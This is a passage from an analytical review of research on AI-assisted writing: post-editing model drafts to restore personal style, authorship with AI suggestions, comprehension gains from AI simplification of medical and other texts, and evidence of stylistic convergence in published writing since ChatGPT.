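The writers in that experiment had to make sure a paragraph reflected their opinion. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can also make a model's draft reflect their style. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from the 81 who finished and edited at least one draft, so the results don't cover people who accept everything unchanged.

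Each participant chose six of eight kinds of writing in which personal style tends to matter, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote two of the texts without help. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned details they supplied into a draft of about 150 words, which they then spent at least two minutes editing to sound more like themselves.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with LUAR, the author-identifying network that Malik and Awan used on blog posts. It scores how similar two texts are, with a maximum of 1. They chose it over five other models because it was the best at identifying these participants from their writing. Given one unassisted text, LUAR ranked the same person's other unassisted text first among 81 candidates 45% of the time. Guessing would do so about 1% of the time.

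The table gives the results as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | +0.55 |
| Similarity to model-written text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the participant's unassisted writing, compared with its similarity to model-written text | −1.43 |
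| Similarity between different people's texts, edited compared with unassisted | +1.42 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited compared with unedited drafts | −0.69 |

Editing clearly worked to some extent. It also moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other people's, so the edits did more than make the text sound human. But the edited texts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the participant's. This gap was even larger when measured with a second style model (g = −2.30).

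On tasks where participants considered personal style very important, editing raised the text's average similarity to their own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The gap between the two scores shrank by roughly two fifths, from about 0.22 to 0.13.

The remaining gap may make the failure look larger than it is. Model-written texts are very similar to one another, so a text can easily score high against them, while a person's own writing varies more. Baumler and colleagues also compared texts of different kinds, such as an edited eulogy with an unassisted apology, and had only two unassisted texts from each person. The similarity between two texts that the same person wrote alone would be a fairer target than a perfect score.

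The edited texts also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the participant's own unassisted writing (g = 1.14). Participants added different personal touches, but they all left in some of the same model style. This fits the conclusion in the title of a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous*, which pools the results of earlier studies. However, creative output can become more homogeneous because people use similar ideas, even if they word them differently, so this general finding doesn't show how much individual style a rewrite removes.

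### What participants noticed and what they left alone

Participants didn't seem to notice the remaining gap. They rated their edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style (g = 0.01), although they had rated the unedited drafts lower. Their ratings of the model-assisted texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (r = 0.24).

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or they may have seen them and not considered them important to how they sound. The edits give some support to both:

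| Feature of the drafts | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Few contractions | Used five times as many in the edited texts |
| 254 em dashes | Removed 23% |
| "Dive" and "endeavor" (fewer than ten uses each) | Removed all of them |
| "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" (about 15 to 30 uses each) | Removed two of each |

The words in the last row each appeared at most once in the participants' unassisted writing, yet nearly all of them stayed in the edited texts. They are ordinary words, so a reader has no reason to object to a single use of "understanding", and only a count across many texts shows that the model uses it more than people do. Contractions are much easier to notice. Van Nuenen's models showed a similar pattern when asked to preserve the author's voice, so people and models may rely on the same few features to judge what seems personal.

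Two published examples show one edit that made the AI's text more like the participant's own writing and one that did not. The first participant edited an AI-written apology to a friend for shouting at her in an Italian restaurant, changing the spelling to British English, putting "wrongly" in brackets, and admitting to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The text's similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20, and an AI detector's estimate that it was AI-written fell from near certainty to almost zero. The second participant edited wedding vows, replacing "quick wit" and "curiosity" with "love" and making a few other small changes. The vows still included "road trips at dawn" and "cozy nights on the couch", and their similarity to the participant's own writing fell slightly.

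The more characters participants changed, the more the text tended to resemble their own writing (r = 0.32). It made no clear difference whether they spread many small edits over the draft or made a few long ones.

Some of the most effective edits contained mistakes. One participant added two sentences with the typo "anotjer" and no spaces after two of the commas, which raised the text's similarity to that person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When Baumler and colleagues corrected the apparent mistakes, the similarity fell to 0.70. The participant had also left out the space after every comma in the unassisted texts, so this was a habit, though the participant might not want to keep it. Anyone who post-edits a draft and then asks a model to check the grammar would lose this part of the regained style.

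Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would rather edit a model's draft than write alone the next time personal style mattered, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft as it was. Those who preferred to write alone ranked the drafts' lack of originality higher as a reason than the others ranked originality. The two groups didn't differ in how much the effort of fixing the style mattered to their choice. However, the participants used made-up details and never sent the texts to anyone. They might be less content with an edited draft if they had to read the vows aloud. The study also didn't test whether a close friend would notice what the writer had missed.

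Heavy users in the essay trial knew that their voice had suffered, while Baumler and colleagues' participants felt that theirs was intact, probably because they had been told to repair the style and spent time doing it. If so, a few minutes of editing can make a text feel like one's own even though much of the model's style remains.

### Ownership and suggestions

Writers can recognise their own style in a text and still not feel that they wrote it. Psychologists use "psychological ownership" to mean the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured it among people using an editor in which the AI suggested at most one sentence at a time, and only when asked. The suggestion appeared in grey, and the writer could accept it, change it or keep typing.

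The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", whom the editor presented as a writing coach. On a 7-point scale, they rated their sense of ownership about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also found the work about 0.9 points less demanding. Evaluators rated the texts broadly similar in quality, though slightly lower with the ordinary suggestions.

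This doesn't prove that the suggestions reduced ownership, because the kind of text changed along with the kind of help. People may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email even when they write both alone. A cleaner test would have had some participants write the email with AI and others write the proposal without it.

The effect of personalised suggestions is better established, because only half of the participants received them and the two halves can be compared. The suggestions were based on a short sample of each participant's earlier writing. Participants who received them rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the others did, which made up for nearly half of the apparent loss. The share of their text that came from the model was also about 5 percentage points higher. Ownership therefore doesn't depend only on how much of the text a person wrote, and people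 may accept more suggestions that sound familiar while still feeling more like the author.

Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha studied Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions moved prose towards Western styles. An Indian writer who wants to keep their own style therefore has more to undo than an American who already writes in a Western style.

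Baumler and colleagues saw signs of this extra work when participants changed American spellings to British ones or added religious language to condolence letters and eulogies. They also tested whether members of marginalised groups who wanted their background to come across had to edit more, but the result was inconclusive. For race and ethnicity, they compared 10 non-Hispanic white participants with 23 Hispanic or non-white ones. The drafts started out closer to the white participants' own writing according to one style model, but closer to the other group's according to another, LUAR.

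## Evidence that rewriting helps readers and writers

Losing some individual style may be worthwhile if more people can understand the text. The best evidence that rewriting helps readers comes from simplification, because researchers have tested what people understood after reading simplified texts. The case for polishing depends more on how it helps writers.

### Google's comprehension trial

Guidroz and colleagues ran a large randomised trial at Google, published in May 2025. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash simplify 31 excerpts from sources such as medical papers, legal documents, financial news and classic books, with a system meant to keep all the information. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) distinguishes this from summarising, which may drop information, and explaining, which often adds some. Other Gemini models refined the prompt over 824 cycles, scoring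 each attempt for readability, subtracting penalties for lost or distorted claims, and suggesting a better prompt.

The paper reports 4,563 participants, although its tables add up to 4,813. Each person read excerpts on one of six subjects, and Guidroz and colleagues screened out anyone with a background in that subject. They randomly assigned people to see the original, the simplified version or both, and to answer questions with or without the text in view. Each excerpt had two multiple-choice questions with five options. The researchers wrote the questions from the originals, without seeing the simplified versions.

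When people could see the text while answering, those who read the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and those who read the simplified versions got 48.2%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Random guessing would get 20% right, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, people knew about 30% of the answers after reading the originals and 35% after reading the simplified versions. When people couldn't see the text, scores were up to about 9 points lower for both versions, but the difference between them was still about 4 points.

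The average gain varied widely by subject, at 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. Simplification tended to help most with questions that few people could answer from the original.

The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The original describes "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the simplified version mentions damage to "the lung tissue" and "widespread scarring". The correct option was "Lung tissue is destroyed, and scarring develops." Some people may have just matched the words, since the options were also in plain language. But a patient who learns that fibrosis means scarring has learned something useful.

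The trial admitted only people who spoke English natively or as their primary language, and 93% of participants were native speakers. Two thirds said they were extremely confident in understanding complex written English. Participants were users of a paid survey platform and had no personal reason to care about the texts. The results therefore provide little evidence about the readers who struggle most, or about patients who badly want to understand their own diagnosis.

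### Literature and philosophy

Style matters most in the literature and philosophy excerpts, which came from Wilde, Dostoevsky, Locke, Mill, Paine and Adam Smith. In their written results, Guidroz and colleagues do not mention a gain in correct answers for these texts or for biology. Weighting the overall gain and the four reported gains by the number of participants in each subject gives a rough estimate that biology and literature together averaged about 2 points lower with the simplified versions. The margin of error is around 4 points, so simplification may have made no difference.

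However, people who read the simplified literature and philosophy were significantly more confident in their answers. Across all subjects, confidence rose by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the reported ease of the task rose by 0.33. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

Readers of the rewritten books would lose some of what is in the originals. Wilde's "sullen murmur of the bees" becomes "the low, continuous sound of bees", which removes the mood. Mill's "indispensable" proviso becomes "super important". Paine compares government to clothing, a "badge of lost innocence", and adds that the palaces of kings "are built on the ruins of the bowers of paradise". The simplified version, "Royal palaces are built where beautiful, natural places used to be", loses his image of the Fall.

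The questions couldn't detect that loss. One question was what Paine thought about government and society, and the correct answer was "Government is bad, but we need it", which either version supports. Guidroz and colleagues measured comprehension, and recognition tests such as Malik and Awan's measured style, but neither measured both. Giving the same rewrites to readers and to an author classifier would show whether the most understandable versions are also the hardest to attribute to their authors.

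### Medical documents

The large gain for biomedical papers fits later results on medical documents. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 576 patients without medical training at a German university hospital. Each patient read one of five documents, either as a physician wrote it or as ChatGPT had simplified it for a reading age of 11 to 12. Among the 439 who completed the comprehension questions, those who read a simplified version did much better.

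| Document | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% (not significant) |
| Average | 62.2% | 82.2% |

The average gain was 20 points, about five times the overall gain in Google's trial. One likely reason is that medical reports are full of abbreviations and anatomical terms that patients can't work out from context. Stephan and colleagues suggest that rewriting helped less with the pathology report because its diagnostic categories are abstract and remain hard to understand even after the terms are replaced.

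The study used only one document of each type, so the results may not hold for other pathology reports or discharge summaries. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times and chose a version they had confirmed was complete, whereas a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot gets one unchecked version. All ten versions passed the researchers' check, but independent medical experts did not validate every one.

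*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026) reports similar benefits from two less strictly controlled studies, one with members of the public and one with healthcare students. The AI-rewritten letter improved comprehension in both. Readers of the two letters did equally well only on the date of the follow-up appointment, which both letters stated clearly.

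Most other evidence on medical texts consists of ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies. On average, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.2 out of 5 for the original reports and 4.0 for the simplified ones. The Flesch-Kincaid grade fell by 5 to 6 school years, depending on the type of scan.

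Such ratings probably reflect a real improvement, given Stephan and colleagues' results, but they can't show how large it is. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments in which simplifying descriptions of medical apps also improved perceived understanding, and it calls for tests of actual knowledge.

Readability formulas and readers' ratings can also disagree. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of research on clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT rewrote letters for patients. Only one of five formulas showed a significant improvement, from a reading age of 17 to 16. But 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 out of 5 for the rewritten letters and 2.6 for the originals, and all of them preferred the rewritten version. Explaining a term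 in brackets can help a patient, but it also makes the sentence longer, which can worsen its readability score.

Errors are the main argument against using simplified reports unchecked. Alabed and colleagues found errors in 7.2% of simplified reports and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, although the second figure comes from only two studies. At that rate, a hospital that simplified 100,000 reports a year would send out about 900 with a clinically significant error. Patients can also misunderstand a correct report if it is too hard for them to read, so it is probably safest to give them a checked simplification along with the original.

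### Readers in a second language

Simplifying a text speeds up reading more for second-language readers than for native speakers. Gruteke Klein and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 360 native speakers and 278 second-language readers as they read English newspaper articles. Experienced language teachers, not a language model, had simplified the articles. The time readers spent looking at each word fell by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for second-language readers. Reading speed increased significantly for 42% of the native speakers and 69% of the second-language readers.

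A language model can produce a similar effect. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, combined a model that writes stories with a second model that predicts how long readers will look at each word. For each possible continuation, the system calculates

total score = language score + weight × predicted reading time

A negative weight favours words that people read quickly, and a positive one favours words that slow them down. One story prompt produced the statement that Emma "had come in second place" at a weight of −2, and the phrase "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up" at +2. In a test with 12 native speakers and 12 advanced learners, the weights changed reading times in both groups, but more among the learners. The effect came mostly from word choice.

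This shows how a model can make a text easier to read, but the system wrote new stories rather than rewriting anyone's draft. The readers also got 94% of the comprehension questions right overall, so the experiment is better evidence about reading effort than about understanding.

The evidence that AI simplification improves second-language readers' comprehension is weaker. In *Does AI Simplification of Authentic Blog Texts Improve Reading Comprehension* (Çelik, Yangın Ersanlı and Arslanbay, 2024), 105 Turkish students read a blog post in English and took a ten-question test. They then read ChatGPT's simplified version, reread the original and took the same test again. The average score rose from 42.7 to 60 out of 100, and only two students did worse.

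Some of that gain must come from rereading the post and seeing the questions twice. Çelik and colleagues had no group that read the original twice, so nobody can tell how much. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, compared an original passage with a human and an AI simplification. Neither simplification was easier to understand than the original once the analysis accounted for readers' familiarity with the topic.

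### Readers with disabilities

Studies that include disabled readers tend to be small, and they have found limited benefits from simplification. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) tested German texts on 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 without. Automatic simplification helped the participants with disabilities only modestly, and the others found the simplified texts at least as hard as the originals. The study predates the newest models, and its participants varied widely in reading ability.

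The usual rules for simple writing may also target the wrong features. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* cites an earlier German study in which negation and personal pronouns, which are supposed to be too difficult, caused hardly any problems for 28 people with intellectual disabilities. A model that follows such rules could replace every "she" with a name, making a text repetitive but no easier to understand.

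Good evidence is lacking even for simplified text written by people. Health services often provide "Easy Read" leaflets, which use simple words, short content and pictures. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that people valued the leaflets, but found little evidence that they improved understanding or health. The median study included seven people with intellectual disabilities. The studies cited 20 different sets of guidance, so "Easy Read" doesn't describe one consistent kind of text. According to *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability* (2026), AI tools that produce Easy Read material have not yet been rigorously tested.

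Developers can easily mistake a good readability score for evidence that a tool works. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that adapts texts for different audiences, and evaluates it only with automatic scores. With GPT-4o, texts aimed at scientists scored 74.5 on Flesch Reading Ease and texts aimed at the general public scored 74.8, so by this measure the choice of audience made almost no difference.

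Their own example contains a sentence that no audience could understand, although its words are short and familiar. The original describes an image classifier with "top-1" and "top-5" error rates of 37.5% and 17%, meaning that its best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time and the right answer was missing from its five best guesses 17% of the time. In the simplified version, the program makes a mistake "only 37.5% of the top time".

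Dyslexic readers may need help other than rewriting. *Beyond Simplification* (2026) stresses that supporting them doesn't mean lowering the intellectual content. Many tools change fonts and spacing or read the text aloud, which leaves the author's wording intact. For a novel or a personal essay, trying these first avoids the conflict between style and access.

### Whether polishing makes a text easier to read

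Polishing and simplification change some features of a text in opposite directions. The table compares newspaper articles simplified by teachers, from Gruteke Klein and colleagues' research, with AI rewrites of personal stories, from van Nuenen's experiment. Where van Nuenen's results depend on the prompt, the table uses those for the plain "improve" prompt.

| Feature | Simplification by teachers | Polishing by language models |
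|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | −19% | +7% |
| Letters per word | −4% | +8.5% |
| Surprisal | −0.24 bits | roughly −0.06 to −0.37 bits |

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The figures for polishing are converted from van Nuenen's perplexity scores, and the two studies measured predictability with different language models, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

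Polishing makes a text score as harder to read on a readability formula. A story with 15 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.6. If its sentences become 7% longer and its syllables per word rise by 8.5%, the grade rises to 7.3. But Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that readability formulas, commercial scoring systems and language models' ratings all predict reading ease poorly. Word length, word frequency and surprisal predicted it much better, and surprisal was generally the best.

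These better predictors give conflicting estimates of how polishing affects reading speed. Longer words should slow readers down, but more predictable wording should speed them up. GPT-5.4 made the stories much more predictable and might have made them easier to read overall, while Gemini hardly changed their predictability. An eye-tracking experiment comparing drafts with polished versions could show whether polishing speeds up or slows down reading.

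The experiments with British writers and Wikipedia passages showed that people tend to find AI-edited prose clearer or more fluent. But these are impressions, and Google's trial shows that readers can feel more confident without understanding much more. If a draft is already understandable, rewriting it may improve comprehension only a little.

Polishing probably helps more when errors obscure what the writer meant, but a light correction may be enough in those cases. Polishing can also do harm if it makes a claim stronger or weaker. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) warns of the same problem in simplified science and describes a process in which experts edit the model's version before anyone uses it as a reference.

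### Writers who find writing difficult

For some people, the important question is whether they can write a text at all, or how much effort it takes. *LaMPost* (Goodman et al., 2022) tested an email editor on 19 adults with dyslexia. The options to suggest a subject line and rewrite a selected passage were popular. Telling participants that the editor used AI didn't affect their sense of autonomy or self-expression.

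The researchers concluded that the language models of the time might not be accurate enough for dyslexic writers. Models have improved greatly since then, but someone who finds reading slow and tiring still has more trouble checking whether a rewrite has changed their meaning. A tool that marks each change, or reads the new version aloud, would suit such a writer better than one that returns only the rewritten text.

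The benefits can be greater for people who speak through a communication aid. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS*, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a system that expands abbreviated phrases into full sentences. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, typed with their eyes 29 to 60% faster than with their usual method. Two users are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but any time saved matters when each letter takes deliberate effort.

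When a language model suggests phrases for someone who uses a communication aid, it is drafting rather than rewriting, and the person's own style may never appear in the text. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia and colleagues (2023) had 12 users of communication aids try phrases from a language model. The users expected the phrases to save time and effort, but thought it important that the phrases reflect their own way of communicating. For someone who speaks through these phrases, a generic style affects every conversation. They may reasonably accept it when ordering a coffee but not when talking to a friend.

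### Job applicants

Before chatbots were widely used, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*. A randomly chosen group received help with their resumes from software that flagged errors and suggested improvements. Jobseekers offered this help were 8% more likely to be hired than those without it, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with these hires.

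The 8% increase is relative, so someone with a 10% chance of being hired would have a 10.8% chance with the software. Van Inwegen and colleagues argue that the software helped because clear writing makes an applicant's ability easier for employers to see. If they are right, employers benefit as well as applicants. The software worked more like an advanced spelling checker than a chatbot, so the experiment is better evidence for correcting a résumé than for rewriting one.

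Later evidence on full applications is less encouraging. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, since the effort was a sign of ability, but this stopped after language models became available. Using an economic model, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

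These percentages come from a simulation, so they depend on the model's assumptions. But the two studies are compatible, because correcting spelling removes a distraction, while generating a tailored letter imitates effort that the applicant didn't make. One polished cover letter may stand out, but if every applicant polishes theirs, employers will have to look at something else. A patient's gain from a simplified report doesn't shrink in this way when other patients get one too.

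### The dispute over native-speaker norms

People who write in a second language often ask for polishing so that their English sounds native. One objection is that this strengthens the norm that disadvantages them. If most researchers remove every trace of Japanese or Hindi from their English, editors will see those traces less often, and the writers who keep them will seem more unusual. The norm may also narrow, since AI suggestions can move Indian writers' prose towards Western styles.

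Writers are already judged by the norm of polished English. Amano and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists from eight countries. Non-native speakers reported having papers rejected because of their English about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did. They were also 12.5 times as likely to have been asked to improve their English during revision. A junior researcher who refuses to polish a paper risks rejection and does almost nothing to change the norm.

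That is a strong reply on behalf of individual writers, but it doesn't justify the norm. Journals and universities could change what they ask for while sacrificing much less than an individual writer would. A reviewer can point out an unclear sentence without demanding that a native speaker check the whole paper.

The conflict is also smaller when the writer needs only corrections. In Uluslu and colleagues' experiment, minimal corrections left most traces of the writers' native languages intact. A writer can therefore meet a demand for correct grammar and keep a recognisable style, unless reviewers treat any unfamiliar phrase as an error.

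Sounding native may not help readers. Many people who read research in English are second-language readers, and in Säuberli and colleagues' experiment, word choice affected second-language readers' reading times more than native speakers'. If polishing replaces a plain word with a longer and rarer one, it may slow these readers down, even if it pleases a native-speaking reviewer.

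## Trends in published text since 2022

In the rewriting experiments, a model rewrote every text in the collection. Published writing is more mixed, because some people never use a model, others accept a sentence or two, and others publish whatever it generates. Utami and Sasano found that rewriting weakened the traces of a writer's native language more than the change from one era to the next had, so they treat their experiment as an upper bound on the effect of current practice. Researchers measure how far published texts have converged by comparing writing from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

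### Stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati and colleagues made such a comparison alongside their controlled test of rewriting. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in reply to prompts, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision. All three collections start in January 2018. The news articles end in November 2023, and the stories and abstracts end a year later.

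For each month, Sourati and colleagues calculated how much texts varied on the five complexity measures from their rewriting test, then averaged the five variances. They fitted this model to the monthly figures:

variance = a + b × time + c × launch + d × time since launch

"Launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the trend before the release, c is the sudden jump or drop at the release, and d is the change in the trend after it.

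| Source | Trend before launch | Sudden change at launch | Change in trend after launch | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | Not significant | Downward | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | Not significant | Downward | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Downward (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.114) |

The variance of the arXiv abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. The model assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued in a straight line. If the abstracts were already converging faster each year, perhaps because more researchers used machine translation, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would wrongly include some of that acceleration.

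Sourati and colleagues describe an immediate shock when ChatGPT appeared, but only the news articles show one. It is hard to believe that thousands of local contributors adopted a new tool so quickly. A change in what Patch published seems at least as likely to explain the shock.

### Whether AI use predicts the fall

A Granger test links the change in variance to AI more closely than the launch date does. It compares a forecast of each month's variance based only on the variance in earlier months with one that also uses the share of texts in those months that a detector flagged as AI-written. If the second forecast is reliably better, AI use is said to "Granger-cause" the change. This means only that AI use helps predict the change, and a third factor could still drive both.

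Sourati and colleagues used a statistical criterion to set the number of past months to include, which gave 5 for arXiv and 20 for Reddit and the news. This leaves very little data for Reddit. Its 83 months yield 82 month-to-month changes, and the first 20 of those lack a complete history. The remaining 62 are used to estimate 41 coefficients: 20 for past variance, 20 for past AI use and a constant. More than half of those 62 months also precede ChatGPT's release, when nearly every text the detector flagged must have been a false alarm.

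The 20-month lag is the length of the history that the model uses, and the predictive information could come from any month within it. The lag therefore may not reflect slower adoption on Reddit, as Sourati and colleagues suggest it does. The arXiv result comes from a model that is less complex for the amount of data, although its p-value is not far below 0.05.

The lack of a link in news is even less informative, because the test had only 8 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of months left over after estimating the coefficients. Sourati and colleagues suggest that professional editing may protect news from convergence, but they chose Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do.

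The detector, Binoculars, flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. It rarely flags human writing, but nobody has systematically tested it on mixtures of human and AI writing, such as human drafts polished by AI. It may therefore mainly detect texts that a model wrote outright. Sourati and colleagues argue that the true convergence may be even greater because the detector misses some AI use. That doesn't follow, since they calculated the variance from all the texts, flagged or not.

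### Forty-four years of papers from one conference

A longer record makes it easier to tell whether a change is new or continues an older trend. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023, so Kosch and colleagues treat 2024 as the first year ChatGPT could have influenced the writing.

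The researchers compared papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, then ranked the change against 37 earlier changes between three-year periods. Word length, vocabulary variety and reading difficulty had never risen so much. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, a classifier using only function words would identify the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a split at 2014. Function words depend little on topic, so a shift in research topics can't explain the whole change.

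Kosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models accelerated an existing drift and did not start it. They estimate that the share of long words began to climb in 2021, with papers that authors had submitted in September 2020. The yearly medians give a somewhat different impression:

| Measure | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per word | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |
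| Flesch Reading Ease | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| First-person references per 10,000 words | 169 | 176 | 142 |

Reading ease was clearly falling before 2023, but most of the increase in word length and all of the increase in lexical diversity came later. These changes are also in the same direction as those in the rewriting experiments, in which models used longer and more varied words and fewer first-person pronouns.

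CHI also changed in other ways around the time the tools arrived. It replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, though words lengthened by about the same amount in short and long papers. The number of papers rose from 746 in 2021 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in new authors. Kosch and colleagues did not compare earlier and later papers by the same people, so they can't rule out that the new authors write differently.

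### Richer vocabulary and less variety

Kosch and colleagues' results are compatible with the claim of Sourati and colleagues that language models reduce linguistic diversity, although Kosch and colleagues present them as contradicting it. MTLD measures how varied the words are within one paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another. Texts can use more varied words and still become more alike, as van Nuenen's rewritten stories did. In Sourati and colleagues' three collections, the average complexity scores rose after ChatGPT's release, while their spread fell.

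Kosch and colleagues tested convergence between papers directly, by counting phrases that different papers share. For each year, they repeatedly drew 25 papers, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated what share of the four-word sequences occurred in at least two papers. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise is small and began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. But papers can share a style without sharing four consecutive words, so this result doesn't rule out the kind of convergence that Sourati and colleagues found.

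The phrase count at first produced a false trend because the extracted text included the publisher's copyright notice for papers from some years but not others.

### Research papers and chat messages

Doshi and Li, in *Writing in Symbiosis*, a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, followed computer science preprints on arXiv and messages on the chat platform Discord from 2021 to 2024. They measured how far the writing resembled text of the language-model era by comparing two models. One was a version of GPT-2 that they had trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was Llama 3, from 2024. For each text they calculated

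gap = surprisal per character under GPT-2 − surprisal per character under Llama 3

A large gap means the newer model predicts the text much better than the older one does. By mid-2023 the average gap had risen by 23% on Discord and 15% on arXiv. It then fell from those peaks by 18% and 12% respectively, which would leave both about 1% above their starting points (1.23 × 0.82 ≈ 1.01, and 1.15 × 0.88 ≈ 1.01).

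Doshi and Li attribute the reversal to writers avoiding an AI-like style. Changes in the models are another possible cause. Kosch and colleagues found that "delve" rose at CHI from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. They think newer models had stopped producing some of the words that had become notorious. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a similar split in arXiv abstracts, where Geng and Trotta found that some ChatGPT-associated words declined as others spread. A decline in a familiar sign of AI writing therefore doesn't show that people have stopped using AI.

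Averages also hide differences between people. Doshi and Li grouped 2,100 Discord users by how their writing had changed. About 18% had moved towards the newer style, 21% had stayed away from it or moved further away, and 41% had changed only moderately while writing more about AI. The other 20% fitted no group. Doshi and Li call the first two groups "Adopters" and "Resistors". These names suggest motives, but nobody asked the users about their motives, and someone may count as a Resistor without having thought about AI.

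On arXiv, resemblance to model-era text had largely receded by the end of 2024, but the variance of abstracts was still falling. Both results can be right because one concerns the average style and the other concerns the spread around that average. The results also come from partly different samples, neither of which extends into 2025.

### What before-and-after comparisons cannot separate

A change in text length can look like convergence. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives on one Reddit forum began to write more alike after December 2022. The earlier study had averaged the semantic similarity between comments, using a model that gives longer texts higher scores. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking.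 Because shorter comments scored as less similar, the group seemed to grow more diverse until the shrinking stopped, which looked like a sudden turn towards uniformity.

Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed the original author, topic and date. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. On the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, answers had grown longer, which produced a similar false result. Sourati and colleagues used other measures, but several of these also depend on length, and they describe no adjustment for it.

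Liu and Shu also tested their method on simulated data in which nothing had changed. With 84 months of data, it found a significant break in 10 to 15% of runs, instead of the intended 5%. Sourati and colleagues used a different correction for errors, so their false-alarm rate may differ, but a borderline result such as the p-value of 0.049 for news deserves little weight.

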